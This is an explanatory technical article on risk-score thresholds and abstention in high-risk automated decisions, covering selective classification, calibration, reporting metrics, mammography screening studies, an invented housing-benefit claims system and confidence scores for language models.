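# Risk-score thresholds and abstention in high-risk AI decisions: what to measure and how to justify the threshold

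## How a score and a threshold control an automated decision

A risk-score threshold limits which decisions an automated system may make by itself. The system assigns a numerical risk score to each decision it proposes. If the score is at or below the threshold, the decision takes effect without a person reviewing it. If the score is above the threshold, the system abstains, either passing the case to a person or giving no answer. Researchers have proposed such controls for uses including breast cancer screening, content moderation and business approvals.

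A system that errs in 6 cases out of 100 may err in only 2 out of 100 where its risk score is low, so an organisation can automate the easier cases and leave the rest to people. This reduces harm only if the decisions the system holds back are the ones likely to be wrong, and the people or procedures that take them over do better than the system would have done. The error rate can look reassuring even when one of these conditions is not met.

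### One decision from input to log

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide claims for housing support. (The system and its figures are invented.) The model reads a claim's form, payslips and lease, then proposes a decision, such as paying the full amount. A second calculation gives that proposal a risk score of 0.07, which should mean a 7% chance that the proposal is wrong. The agency has set the threshold at 0.15. The score is below the threshold, so the proposal becomes an accepted decision, meaning that the payment goes out without an official seeing the file.

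The next claimant in the invented system has three part-time employers and two missing payslips. The model again proposes an amount, but the score is 0.31, and the control stops the proposal. Depending on how the agency built it, the system then either flags the claim for an official to decide or refuses to decide it. If it refuses, the claimant is told that the system cannot decide her claim and that she should apply again or visit an office. This differs from a denial because she receives no decision, right or wrong, of the kind she could usually contest. Flagging and refusing both count as abstaining, so a report that gives only the number of held cases does not show how many were flagged and how many were refused.

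Most systems abstain only because a score crosses a threshold, but a model can also be trained to abstain. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model with three outputs, "yes", "no" and "to be decided", which learned the third from training examples with that label. Chandrasekaran still applies a threshold as well. The operator can send undecided cases to human review, a further set of rules, a request for more evidence or another cautious fallback.

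The last step is to log the decision, and in Chandrasekaran's design each record holds an identifier for the input, the model and its version, the probabilities the model computed, the threshold in force and the final outcome. The threshold belongs in the record because it is separate from the model, so an operator can change it without retraining. An investigator can conclude little from a score of 0.14 in an old file without knowing whether the threshold that day was 0.15 or 0.10. Such a log makes it possible to review a decision but, as Chandrasekaran points out, does not make the decision correct.

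### Case risk and decision risk

The threshold should act on decision risk, which is the chance that the system's decision in a given case is wrong or harmful. The word "risk" can also mean case risk, which is the chance that the person or thing being assessed has a condition such as cancer or will have an outcome such as a loan default, and the control has to keep the two separate.

If a model gives a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a 50% chance of cancer, the case risk is very high, but the decision to call the woman back for further tests is easy. Few doctors would call it a mistake even if the tests found nothing. If the model scores another mammogram at 1% and reports "no cancer" when a tumour is there, the estimated case risk is low, but the decision is about the worst the system can make, because the woman goes home and nobody looks again. A control that compares the cancer score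 with the threshold stops the first exam and lets the second through.

People confuse case risk with decision risk because the two are equal when the system calls an exam normal. Suppose that the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", and let *p* be the probability of cancer, which is the case risk. The answer "no cancer" is then wrong with probability *p*, and the answer "cancer" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. A low estimate of *p* therefore shows that a "no cancer" answer is safe only if the estimate is accurate. That estimate comes from the same model whose mistakes the control is meant to catch, and a model that misses a tumour will tend to produce a low *p*.

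Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a model that produced a probability of malignancy and a separate measure of how uncertain that probability was, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise two radiologists read the exam, as is standard in the Netherlands. The researchers applied this rule retrospectively to Dutch screening exams from 2003 to 2018. The AI would have decided 38% of exams alone, with almost no change in recalls (23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 with standard reading) or in cancers found (6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7).

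The rule sorted the exams into "certain" and "uncertain" groups. Cancer was about equally common in both, at 9.8 per 1,000 certain exams and 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The uncertainty measure therefore separated exams by how well the model could read them rather than by the women's risk of cancer. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random exam with cancer above a random exam without, was 0.96 in the certain group and 0.87 in the uncertain group. Two of the cancers had malignancy scores of 40 and 44, too low for the AI to recall the women, and only the high uncertainty would have sent those exams to radiologists. The rule would have missed another woman's early cancer, because her exam had a score of 30 that the model classed as certain. The results are retrospective and come from one region. Verboom called for further research, ideally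 a prospective trial, to find out how much reading time the rule would save radiologists.

Many designs have only the cancer score. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested reporting every low-scoring exam as normal and having radiologists read the rest, using a set of 2,652 exams. On a scale of 1 to 10, a threshold of 5 reduced the reading workload by 47%, but radiologists would not have read 7% of the true-positive exams. A threshold of 2 reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the true-positive exams. About a quarter of the exams in the set showed cancer, far more than in real screening, so the workload reductions would not carry over directly, but the excluded cancers show that a low score does not rule out cancer.

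Tools in use also give low scores to some exams of women who have cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers found after a negative screening exam in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The tool had given 8 of those exams a low score and one an elevated score. Radiologists had read all 18 exams as negative, so these figures don't measure how often a low score is wrong. In the AI arm of a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Doctors sent 8,032 of them for further review anyway and found 20 cancers. That is a tiny share of the exams tagged normal, but it is a minimum because it excludes any cancers that doctors did not pursue.

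In the hypothetical benefit-claims system, the same mistake would be to compare the threshold with the probability that a claimant is ineligible. Officials would then spend their time reviewing claims from people whose income is clearly over the limit, where a denial is almost certainly correct. Meanwhile, a payment calculated from a misread payslip would go through without review.

Case risk is still useful in the design because it indicates what is at stake. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises, the software sent exams with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. Every exam therefore had a human reader, and case risk determined only how many. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a scheme that used both kinds of risk by sending a radiologist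 every exam that looked suspicious and every exam on which the algorithm was not confident.

A patient's estimated risk may also be uncertain. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a patient with a brain injury whose estimated risk of a bad outcome is 0.59. If the 95% uncertainty interval runs from 0.477 to 0.693, the patient is at high risk anywhere in that range. If it runs from 0.081 to 0.891, the estimate may be too vague to guide treatment. Near a threshold, even small differences in the estimate can change the decision. In another example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 0.05 or more. The standard calculation gives him a risk of 0.051, but one that accounts for the model's uncertainty gives 0.047. A narrow interval does not guarantee a safe decision, because when a risk is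 precisely estimated at 0.5, a yes-or-no prediction will still be wrong half the time.

### A month of claims, and the terms for describing it

The table shows one month in the invented benefit-claims system, with the threshold at 0.15.

| Invented example | Claims | Wrong if the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.15 or less: decided alone | 8,000 | 160 |
| Score above 0.15: held | 2,000 | 440 |
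| All claims | 10,000 | 600 |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides alone, here 80%, and the abstention rate is the other 20%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted decisions only, here 2%, against 6% if the system decided everything. In the notation that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use, *f* is the model that proposes an answer and *g* is a second function that equals 1 when the system accepts a case and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is then the average of *g* over all cases:

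Φ = E[*g*(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on accepted cases, where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

R = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y) · *g*(X)] / Φ

Many systems reverse the scale by computing a confidence score instead of a risk score and accepting a case when the score is high enough, but the control is the same. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach.

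Holding claims does not by itself correct the 440 errors among them. If the hypothetical agency flags all 2,000 held claims, the month ends with 160 wrong decisions if its officials decide every one correctly, but 600 if they accept every decision the system proposes. Selective risk is 2% in both cases. The held claims also include 1,560 that the system would have got right, and those claimants wait without any benefit.

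A score is calibrated when about 10% of the decisions scored 10% turn out to be wrong, and likewise for other scores. With a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.15 lets the system act alone on decisions with up to a 15% chance of error. This limits the risk of each accepted decision, and the average risk can be much lower, so the invented system can have a threshold of 0.15 and a selective risk of 2%. How much risk to allow on a single decision depends on how bad an error is compared with holding a case.

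Nobody can tell at the moment of decision which accepted claims are wrong, so the agency needs validation data, meaning cases with known right answers that were not used in training. A threshold chosen for its performance on certain cases tends to look better on those cases than on new ones. Verboom's group therefore split its data by patient, chose the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) requires three separate sets: one to train the model, one to fix the candidate thresholds, and one, used only once, to certify the result.

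The mathematical guarantee assumes that all the cases come from the same source, and it does not apply if that stops being true. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those in its validation data. In the invented example, a change in the benefit rules would cause it, and so would many claims from people whose kind of job was rare in the old files.

### Chow's reject option

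The idea goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in decision theory. He assigned weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", in which the machine declines to name the character, and looked for the system with the best overall result. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Under Chow's rule, the machine abstains when the most likely class has a probability below 1 − *t*. The threshold *t* therefore limits decision risk, which is the chance that the machine's best answer is wrong. No other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate.

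That result depends on the true probabilities, which Chow assumed were known. A working system has to estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, brought the idea into the theory of learning from examples under the name "selective classification". They asked how much coverage a system can keep at a given error rate, for instance 2%, when it learns from a finite sample. They showed that in some problems a system that must never err has to abstain on every case, even though a perfect rule exists.

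### How a threshold can give false assurance

False assurance is trust in a control that goes beyond the evidence for it. If the score does not track errors, the held cases are no more likely to be wrong than the accepted ones, and the threshold slows the system without making it safer. Validation data from other settings can overstate how well a system will perform locally. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI screening tools but a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting, and concludes that a new programme cannot rely on the pooled figure without a local test. A good average can also hide a group whose accepted decisions are often wrong, and Lenders and colleagues warn that abstention sometimes reduces errors only for the majority. Reviewers may approve whatever the system proposed, so that flagging a case does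 not change its outcome. The data can also change while the threshold stays fixed. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) cites early experiments on drifting data in which abstaining at a fixed threshold brought no significant gain.

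## Building the risk score and testing it

In the invented claims system, we took the risk scores of 0.07 for one claim and 0.31 for another as given. The people building a real system have to decide what the score should predict, find a way to compute it, and test it on cases with known answers.

### What the score should predict

For most controls, the risk score should predict error. This suits systems whose mistakes are all about equally serious, and an organisation can check the score by counting mistakes.

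When some mistakes are much worse than others, the score should predict expected harm, which is the chance of error multiplied by its severity. Suppose the hypothetical agency counts a small overpayment as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful denial, which may cause a family to lose its home, as 50. A payment with a 20% chance of error has an expected harm of 0.2. A denial with a 2% chance has an expected harm of 1, so the agency should hold the denial first, although the payment is ten times as likely to be wrong. The severity figures are a matter of judgement and can't be derived from data alone. Chandrasekaran notes that acting on a case that called for review can do more harm than an unnecessary review, but leaves whoever deploys the model to set the figures for each. Storing the chance of error and its severity separately helps a reviewer tell a likely error from a serious one.

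A third possible target is unfamiliarity, or how much an input differs from the training data. This suits inputs the system was never built to handle, such as a holiday photo uploaded in place of a lease, but it is a poor substitute for the chance of error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. A familiar input can also be ambiguous and receive low confidence. A system in use will receive both new inputs and hard familiar ones, yet researchers often test the two separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticises this practice even in work on a score meant for both.

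When a system outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, "error" has to be defined differently. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of "no cancer" would probably be right, but it would leave out the 30% risk, which might change the patient's care. They therefore train a second model to withhold predictions when the stated probability is unreliable.

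### Ways to compute it

The cheapest score comes from the model's own output. A neural network that chooses among several answers computes a number *z* for each one and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The risk score is 1 minus the largest probability. If the invented claims model gives 0.93 to "pay in full", 0.05 to "pay in part" and 0.02 to "deny", the score is 0.07. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large comparison in which this simple score was often hard to beat.

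The top probability fails as a risk score when the model is confidently wrong, for example when it misses a tumour and scores the case as low risk. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why, using an image classifier that represents each picture as 768 numbers. For any given picture, small changes in those numbers affect the top probability along only one direction, so the picture can drift away from the normal examples of its class in the other 767 while the top probability barely moves. Shin and Kim measure part of that drift as the distance to correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation. They then combine this distance with the top probability. On their main measure, the combination did at least as well as the top probability alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were largest on natural pictures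 unlike the training data and very small where the top probability already ranked errors well.

Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as risk. Rabanser and Papernot trained five networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. Of the four methods they compared on a set of small photographs, this one came closest to ranking every wrong answer as riskier than every right one. It works because the networks fail on different pictures. If the models make the same mistake, they agree and the risk score stays low.

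Language models share many mistakes. When several models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the wrong votes had at least one dissenter. A rule that held every question with any dissent would catch about nine in ten of the wrong votes, but would also hold every correct vote that had even one dissenter.

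Choosing better models or different suppliers may not make the models' errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes. It also found that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

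A score can also measure distance from reference data. The usual method takes the vector of features *e*(x) that the network computes just before its answer, and finds the nearest class average *μ*_c:

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

In this formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, Σ describes how the features vary in the training data, so a deviation counts for more where that data varies little. The distance can only use features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network's training had never required it to tell a dog from a cat. In larger tests, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those features required examples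 of the unfamiliar inputs the score was meant to detect.

According to Shin and Kim, distance methods of this kind consistently do worse than the top probability at detecting errors on familiar inputs. This is plausible in the invented claims system, where a claim with one misread digit on a payslip looks like thousands of others, while a fisherman's seasonal income may be unusual but still easy to calculate. Distance makes more sense as an additional check on inputs than as the only risk score.

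The last method is to train a second model on past decisions, each labelled right or wrong. It can learn patterns that the first model's probabilities don't reflect, such as a cluster of mistakes in claims with three employers. But training it requires many known mistakes, and at the invented system's error rate of 6%, officials would have to check 1,000 claims to find 60. The second model also learns the mistakes of one particular system, so it needs to be tested again when a new version of that system is introduced. Even if nobody deploys the second model, it is useful for checking the existing score. Rabanser and Papernot show that if the second model predicts errors better, the existing score isn't using all the available information.

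### Scores for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. Developers often average the logarithms of these probabilities instead, so that long answers do not look risky just for their length. Such a score works best when the answer is one of a few fixed words, such as "yes" or "no". In longer text, it partly measures how predictable the wording is. For example, "You will receive 412 euros" and "The amount due is 412 euros" may both be right, but the probability is split between them, so each scores lower.

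Some providers withhold token probabilities from customers. Where they are available, a common risk score is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, found that entropy thresholds were unreliable when the model faced different questions from those used to set the threshold.

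A developer can instead ask the model how confident it is. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues tested a simple version in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), asking "Can you correctly answer this question?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On mathematics problems, selecting answers this way was often no better than answering everything. The same question worked best among the simple methods for avoiding toxic text, so a result for one kind of error may not apply to another.

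Training can make stated confidence more honest. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use for comparison a method called RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

r = correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns only −0.01. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is highest at q = p, so neither bluffing nor false modesty pays. That holds for the questions used in training, and the developer still has to test the stated figures on others.

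The third option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the writing, and count how many answers agree. This needs no access to the inside of the model. But as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows, a vote among repeated answers converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If the correctness of any two answers has a correlation ρ, then *N* answers are worth only

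N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, twenty answers are worth about three, and no number of further answers can bring the figure above 3.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the two parts of the problem in questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The random part of the error was almost uncorrelated from one answer to the next, so averaging removes it. The part that belonged to the question remained, and different models tended to share it. Repeated answers therefore reveal where a model is unstable, and say little about where it is consistently wrong.

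All of these scores need a definition of error. Error is easy to define for a multiple-choice question and hard to define for free text. A letter in the invented claims system might state the right amount but the wrong appeal deadline. The agency could count an error whenever any statement is false, or only when a false or missing statement would change what the claimant receives or does. The second definition reflects harm more closely but takes more judgement to apply. Before it trains or tests the score, the agency has to choose a definition and decide whether one mistake makes the whole letter wrong.

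Someone or something must also apply the definition. Xie and colleagues used a language model to judge whether text amounted to an abstention. Developers can also use one to judge correctness, but language models make mistakes in these judgments. Fixed answer keys contain errors too. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong answer in the key. If that many answers were actually wrong, developers could not use the key to confirm a selective risk of 2%.

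### CorrectGuard, a second model that checks a safety filter

Many AI services run a safety filter that flags harmful requests and attacks in incoming messages. Privacy rules often forbid staff to read those messages, so the operator cannot check the filter's verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds a second model that takes a message and the filter's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. This second model does not need access to the filter's internals.

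The Microsoft researchers ran three filters on 13 public data sets with known answers and recorded which verdicts were correct. They trained the second model on 12 of the sets, tested it on the thirteenth, and repeated this until each set had served as the test. This simulates a move to unfamiliar kinds of messages and is a harder test than using new examples from the same sets. The filters did poorly. Qwen3Guard, for example, was right 68% of the time on average across the sets and missed 46% of the messages it should have flagged.

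The best selector for Qwen3Guard was a small language model that the researchers had adapted to the task. Its score came from the probabilities it gave the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect". If the operator accepted the 60% of verdicts with the best scores, one in five would still be wrong. Accepting only about 36% would lower the error rate to 10%. Both are real improvements on accepting everything, but the researchers found these cutoffs using the correct answers for the test sets. An operator who can't read the messages doesn't have those answers and would have to use a threshold set on other data.

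Some services do not let even a machine read the original text, so the researchers tested a compressed version. They removed personal details, turned each message into 3,072 numbers, kept only whether each number was positive or negative, and added random noise. With this input, the second model could keep less than 2% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts at an error rate of 10%. It still ranked errors slightly better than chance overall, with an AUC of 0.58, but a control also needs a large group of cases at the safe end of the ranking. The risk-coverage curves in the next section show this.

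A much larger model, GPT-5.4, gave the most accurate judgements when given ten labelled examples. But the service did not supply token probabilities, so the model returned only a verdict of correct or incorrect, and an operator would have no score on which to set a threshold.

### Stopping a language model before it finishes

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and a score can be computed along the way. Davidov and colleagues use such a score to decide when to stop the model. They collect complete solutions, label each one by whether its final answer was right, and train a small network to predict that label from the model's internal state at every token. During use, the network updates its estimated chance of success after each token, and the model stops when that estimate falls below the value of the fallback. If handing the problem to a person is worth 0.3 on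 a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, the model should stop as soon as the estimate drops below 30%.

Given the true probabilities, this rule never does worse on average than finishing every solution. It can do worse than a single later check, because some solutions look hopeless and then recover. The network only estimates the probabilities, so the researchers tested the method on hard competition problems from the OlympiadBench collection. The model Phi-3 solved 16% of them without abstaining. When the method stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 91%.

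The control brings these gains but also removes many correct answers. Of 100 problems, Phi-3 with the control would answer 10 and get about 6 right. Without it, the model would get 16 right and 84 wrong. The tradeoff makes sense if a wrong answer does damage and someone else can take over the other 90 problems, but much less sense if the user is left without an answer.

Xie and colleagues try to detect questions that can't be answered because information is missing. Their method needs only the text of the model's reasoning, in which it counts 102 phrases like "impossible to determine". To set the threshold, they run the model on answerable questions and record the highest density of these phrases in each solution. With 199 solutions and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 190th smallest of these values. A new answerable question from the same source then has at most a 5% chance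 of a false stop. The guarantee does not limit the rate of wrong answers.

It is also possible to train the model itself to give up, which Arora and colleagues do with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". Simple training on this reward often failed. In a maze task, a standard method learned always to take the fallback whenever the reward for it was 0.3 or more. The researchers therefore changed the objective to

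(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

where *c* sets the degree of caution. The logarithms keep a strong training signal even when the model has almost stopped succeeding. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success.

The selective risk was still high. If the original model was wrong on 79.1% of problems, it was right on at most 20.9%, and the cautious model was right on at most 17.8%. At least about a third of the answers the cautious model gave were therefore wrong. The method also produces no separate risk score. The operator selects one of five instructions about caution and has to measure what each one does.

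Early stopping can also be used to save computing time. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the score estimates whether the answer has already settled, making further reasoning unnecessary. A settled answer can still be wrong, so a threshold on this score does not protect against errors.

### Hand-weighted sums

Many organisations build a score by listing risk factors, giving each a weight and adding them up. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, do this for an AI system that proposes changes to a mobile network, such as switching a radio cell to sleep mode. One version of their control computes

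r = 0.3 × action risk + 0.3 × age of the data + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × resource use

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues call the weights "hand-assigned operator defaults". A proposal to put a cell to sleep has an action risk of 0.5. If the data has reached half its permitted age, there is no conflict with other instructions, and resource use is 30%, the weighted sum is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.36.

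This calculation doesn't make 0.36 a 36% chance of harm. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1, but nobody derived them from how often such actions went wrong. The action risk can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so the score always stays within 0.06 to 0.94, however safe or dangerous the action is. Doubling all the weights and the threshold would double every supposed probability without changing any decision.

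Adding the factors together can also hide a danger. A low-risk action with fresh data and spare resources scores 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26 even when it completely conflicts with another instruction. That is below the 0.30 limit for immediate approval in the energy-saving case. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking for conflicts separately, whatever the total score.

The probabilities come from a different model, which is fitted to simulated decisions labelled safe or unsafe and then calibrated on other simulated runs. The version that computes the weighted sum also requires this model's upper estimate of the unsafe rate to stay within a limit, and another version omits the sum. A weighted sum can still be a reasonable way to rank cases when there is no data, but users should describe it as an index and test whether high values go with more errors.

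### Ranking and calibration

A risk score should rank errors above correct decisions, so that the cases held are those most likely to be wrong. It should also be calibrated, so that a threshold of 0.15 means a 15% chance of error. A score can meet either requirement without meeting the other, as the invented month of 10,000 claims shows. The system was wrong on 2% of 8,000 claims and on 22% of the other 2,000.

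| Invented score | Given to the 8,000 claims | Given to the 2,000 claims | Ranks errors? | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.06 | No (AUC 0.50) | Yes | 0.056 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 | Yes (AUC 0.78) | No | 0.056 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.22 | Yes (AUC 0.78) | Yes | 0.050 |

Score A gives every claim the average error rate. Fisch and colleagues use such a constant prediction to show that calibration alone does not make a model useful. Score B ranks the claims correctly but underestimates their risk. With a threshold of 0.15, scores A and B let through all 10,000 claims, including all 600 errors, while score C holds the 2,000 riskier claims and lets through 160 errors.

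The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Cases are sorted into bands by score, and the error is the average gap between each band's mean score and its actual error rate, weighted by the number of cases in the band. For score B this gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.042. The error is small because most claims are safe, but the score is 17 percentage points too low for the claims that matter most. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and it is the same for A and B to three decimal places.

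Only B is easy to repair. An agency with enough checked claims can turn B into C by replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.05 with 0.22. A can't be repaired this way because it gives the same number to claims that differ. Rabanser and Papernot point out that recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which cases are accepted at any given coverage. In their tests, a standard method called temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's *z* values by one constant, clearly improved calibration but hardly improved the choice of which cases to accept. They also warn against grouping scores into a few wide bins, because all cases in a bin then tie and the choice between them becomes arbitrary.

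Which test matters more depends on how the organisation sets its threshold. If the agency decides to hold the riskiest 20% of claims, whatever their scores, the scores only need to rank the claims correctly. With either B or C, the agency would hold the same claims and catch 440 errors, while with A it would have to choose at random and would catch about 120. If the agency sets the threshold at the chance of error it is willing to accept, or at the value of a human review, the scores have to be accurate as probabilities. Davidov and colleagues draw the same distinction for early stopping.

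CorrectGuard resembles score B. Its best AUC for ranking was 0.78. The same pairing of filter and second model had an expected calibration error of 0.206, so its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy in use and recommend choosing the threshold from measured error rates.

### What the system should expose for each decision

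For the invented claimant with two missing payslips, the record could look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.31 |
| Meaning | Estimated chance that the proposed amount is wrong, calibrated on claims decided in 2025 |
| Threshold | 0.15 |
| Version | Claims model 4.2, score model 1.3, threshold policy 7 |
| Reason for abstaining | Score above threshold; two payslips missing |

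The record should state what the score means, because 0.31 could equally be an expected harm, a distance or a weighted sum. It should also state whether anyone has calibrated the score, and on what data. The version has three parts because each can change independently. If an agency retrains its score model, 0.31 may no longer mean what it did, even if the claims model and the threshold stay the same. Chandrasekaran notes that recording the policy version as well lets reviewers replay old decisions and compare policies.

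The reason for abstaining should determine what happens next. Liu and colleagues attach a machine-readable receipt to every refusal, with a code for the cause, the conditions that failed and, where possible, a hint for fixing them. Outdated data calls for a fresh reading, while a conflict calls for a change of plan, even if both refusals have the same score. In the claims example, a claimant who reads "two payslips missing" knows what to send.

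The recorded reason has to come from the rule that stopped the decision. A check for missing documents can supply one directly, but a score computed from a network's internal state usually cannot. Xie and colleagues criticise such methods because it is hard to interpret why a particular stop occurred. In that case the accurate entry is only "score above threshold". An explanation that a language model writes afterwards may sound more helpful, but the reviewer could not tell whether it was related to the score.

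## Which figures to report

An organisation can't tell from the record of a single decision whether the control works. It has to count the errors across many decisions whose right answers it knows, and the resulting percentage depends on which total it divides by. In the invented month of claims, the system made 160 wrong decisions on its own. These are 2% of the claims it decided on its own, 1.6% of all claims, and 27% of the 600 errors it would have made without a threshold. All three figures are accurate, so a supplier who reports only one can choose the most flattering.

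### Measures at one threshold

The table gives six measures for three invented controls. "Threshold" is the control described so far, set at 0.15. "Lottery" holds 2,000 claims drawn at random. "Half held" is a rival system that makes the same number of errors on the same claims but holds 5,000 of those claims.

| Invented figures | Threshold | Lottery | Half held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (accepted ÷ all) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
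| Abstention rate (held ÷ all) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Selective risk (wrong accepted ÷ accepted) | 160 / 8,000 = 2% | 480 / 8,000 = 6% | 75 / 5,000 = 1.5% |
| Silent error rate (wrong accepted ÷ all) | 160 / 10,000 = 1.6% | 480 / 10,000 = 4.8% | 75 / 10,000 = 0.75% |
| Errors caught (wrong held ÷ all wrong) | 440 / 600 = 73% | 120 / 600 = 20% | 525 / 600 = 88% |
| Needless holds (right held ÷ held) | 1,560 / 2,000 = 78% | 1,880 / 2,000 = 94% | 4,475 / 5,000 = 90% |

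An error counts as caught once the control holds the claim, even if no official then corrects the error. To compute the last two rows, the agency has to keep the system's proposed decision on every held claim and find out whether it was right. If the agency discards those proposals, it can report how many claims it held but not how many of those holds caught an error.

The lottery shows what to expect from a score that carries no information. Selective risk stays at 6%, the error rate for the whole month, because claims drawn at random contain the same proportion of errors as the rest. The silent error rate still falls from 6% to 4.8%, but only because the system decides fewer claims. A supplier could truthfully report that its control had stopped a fifth of all errors even if the score was useless. Reports should therefore give the abstention rate alongside the share of errors caught. Catching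 73% of the errors by holding 20% of the claims is far better than the 20% expected by chance.

The rate of needless holds is also easier to judge when compared with the rate for a random draw. Errors are rare, so even a good score will hold many correct decisions. Of every 100 files that the threshold sends to officials, 78 are held needlessly and 22 contain an error, compared with 6 errors in every 100 files drawn at random.

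The rival system shows why an error rate means little without its abstention rate. If both suppliers advertise only selective risk, the rival looks better, at 1.5% against 2%, even though it holds 3,000 more claims. Holding them catches only 85 more errors, or one for every 35 extra claims. If the agency kept its own system and held another 3,000 of the accepted claims at random, it would catch about 60 more errors.

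The lower rate may not leave fewer wrong decisions at the end of the month. Suppose officials correct nine in ten errors when they have 2,000 held claims to read, but only two in three when they have 5,000. The month then ends with 204 wrong decisions under the threshold and 250 under the rival. In the extreme case, a system could report a selective risk of zero by accepting a single easy claim and deciding it correctly.

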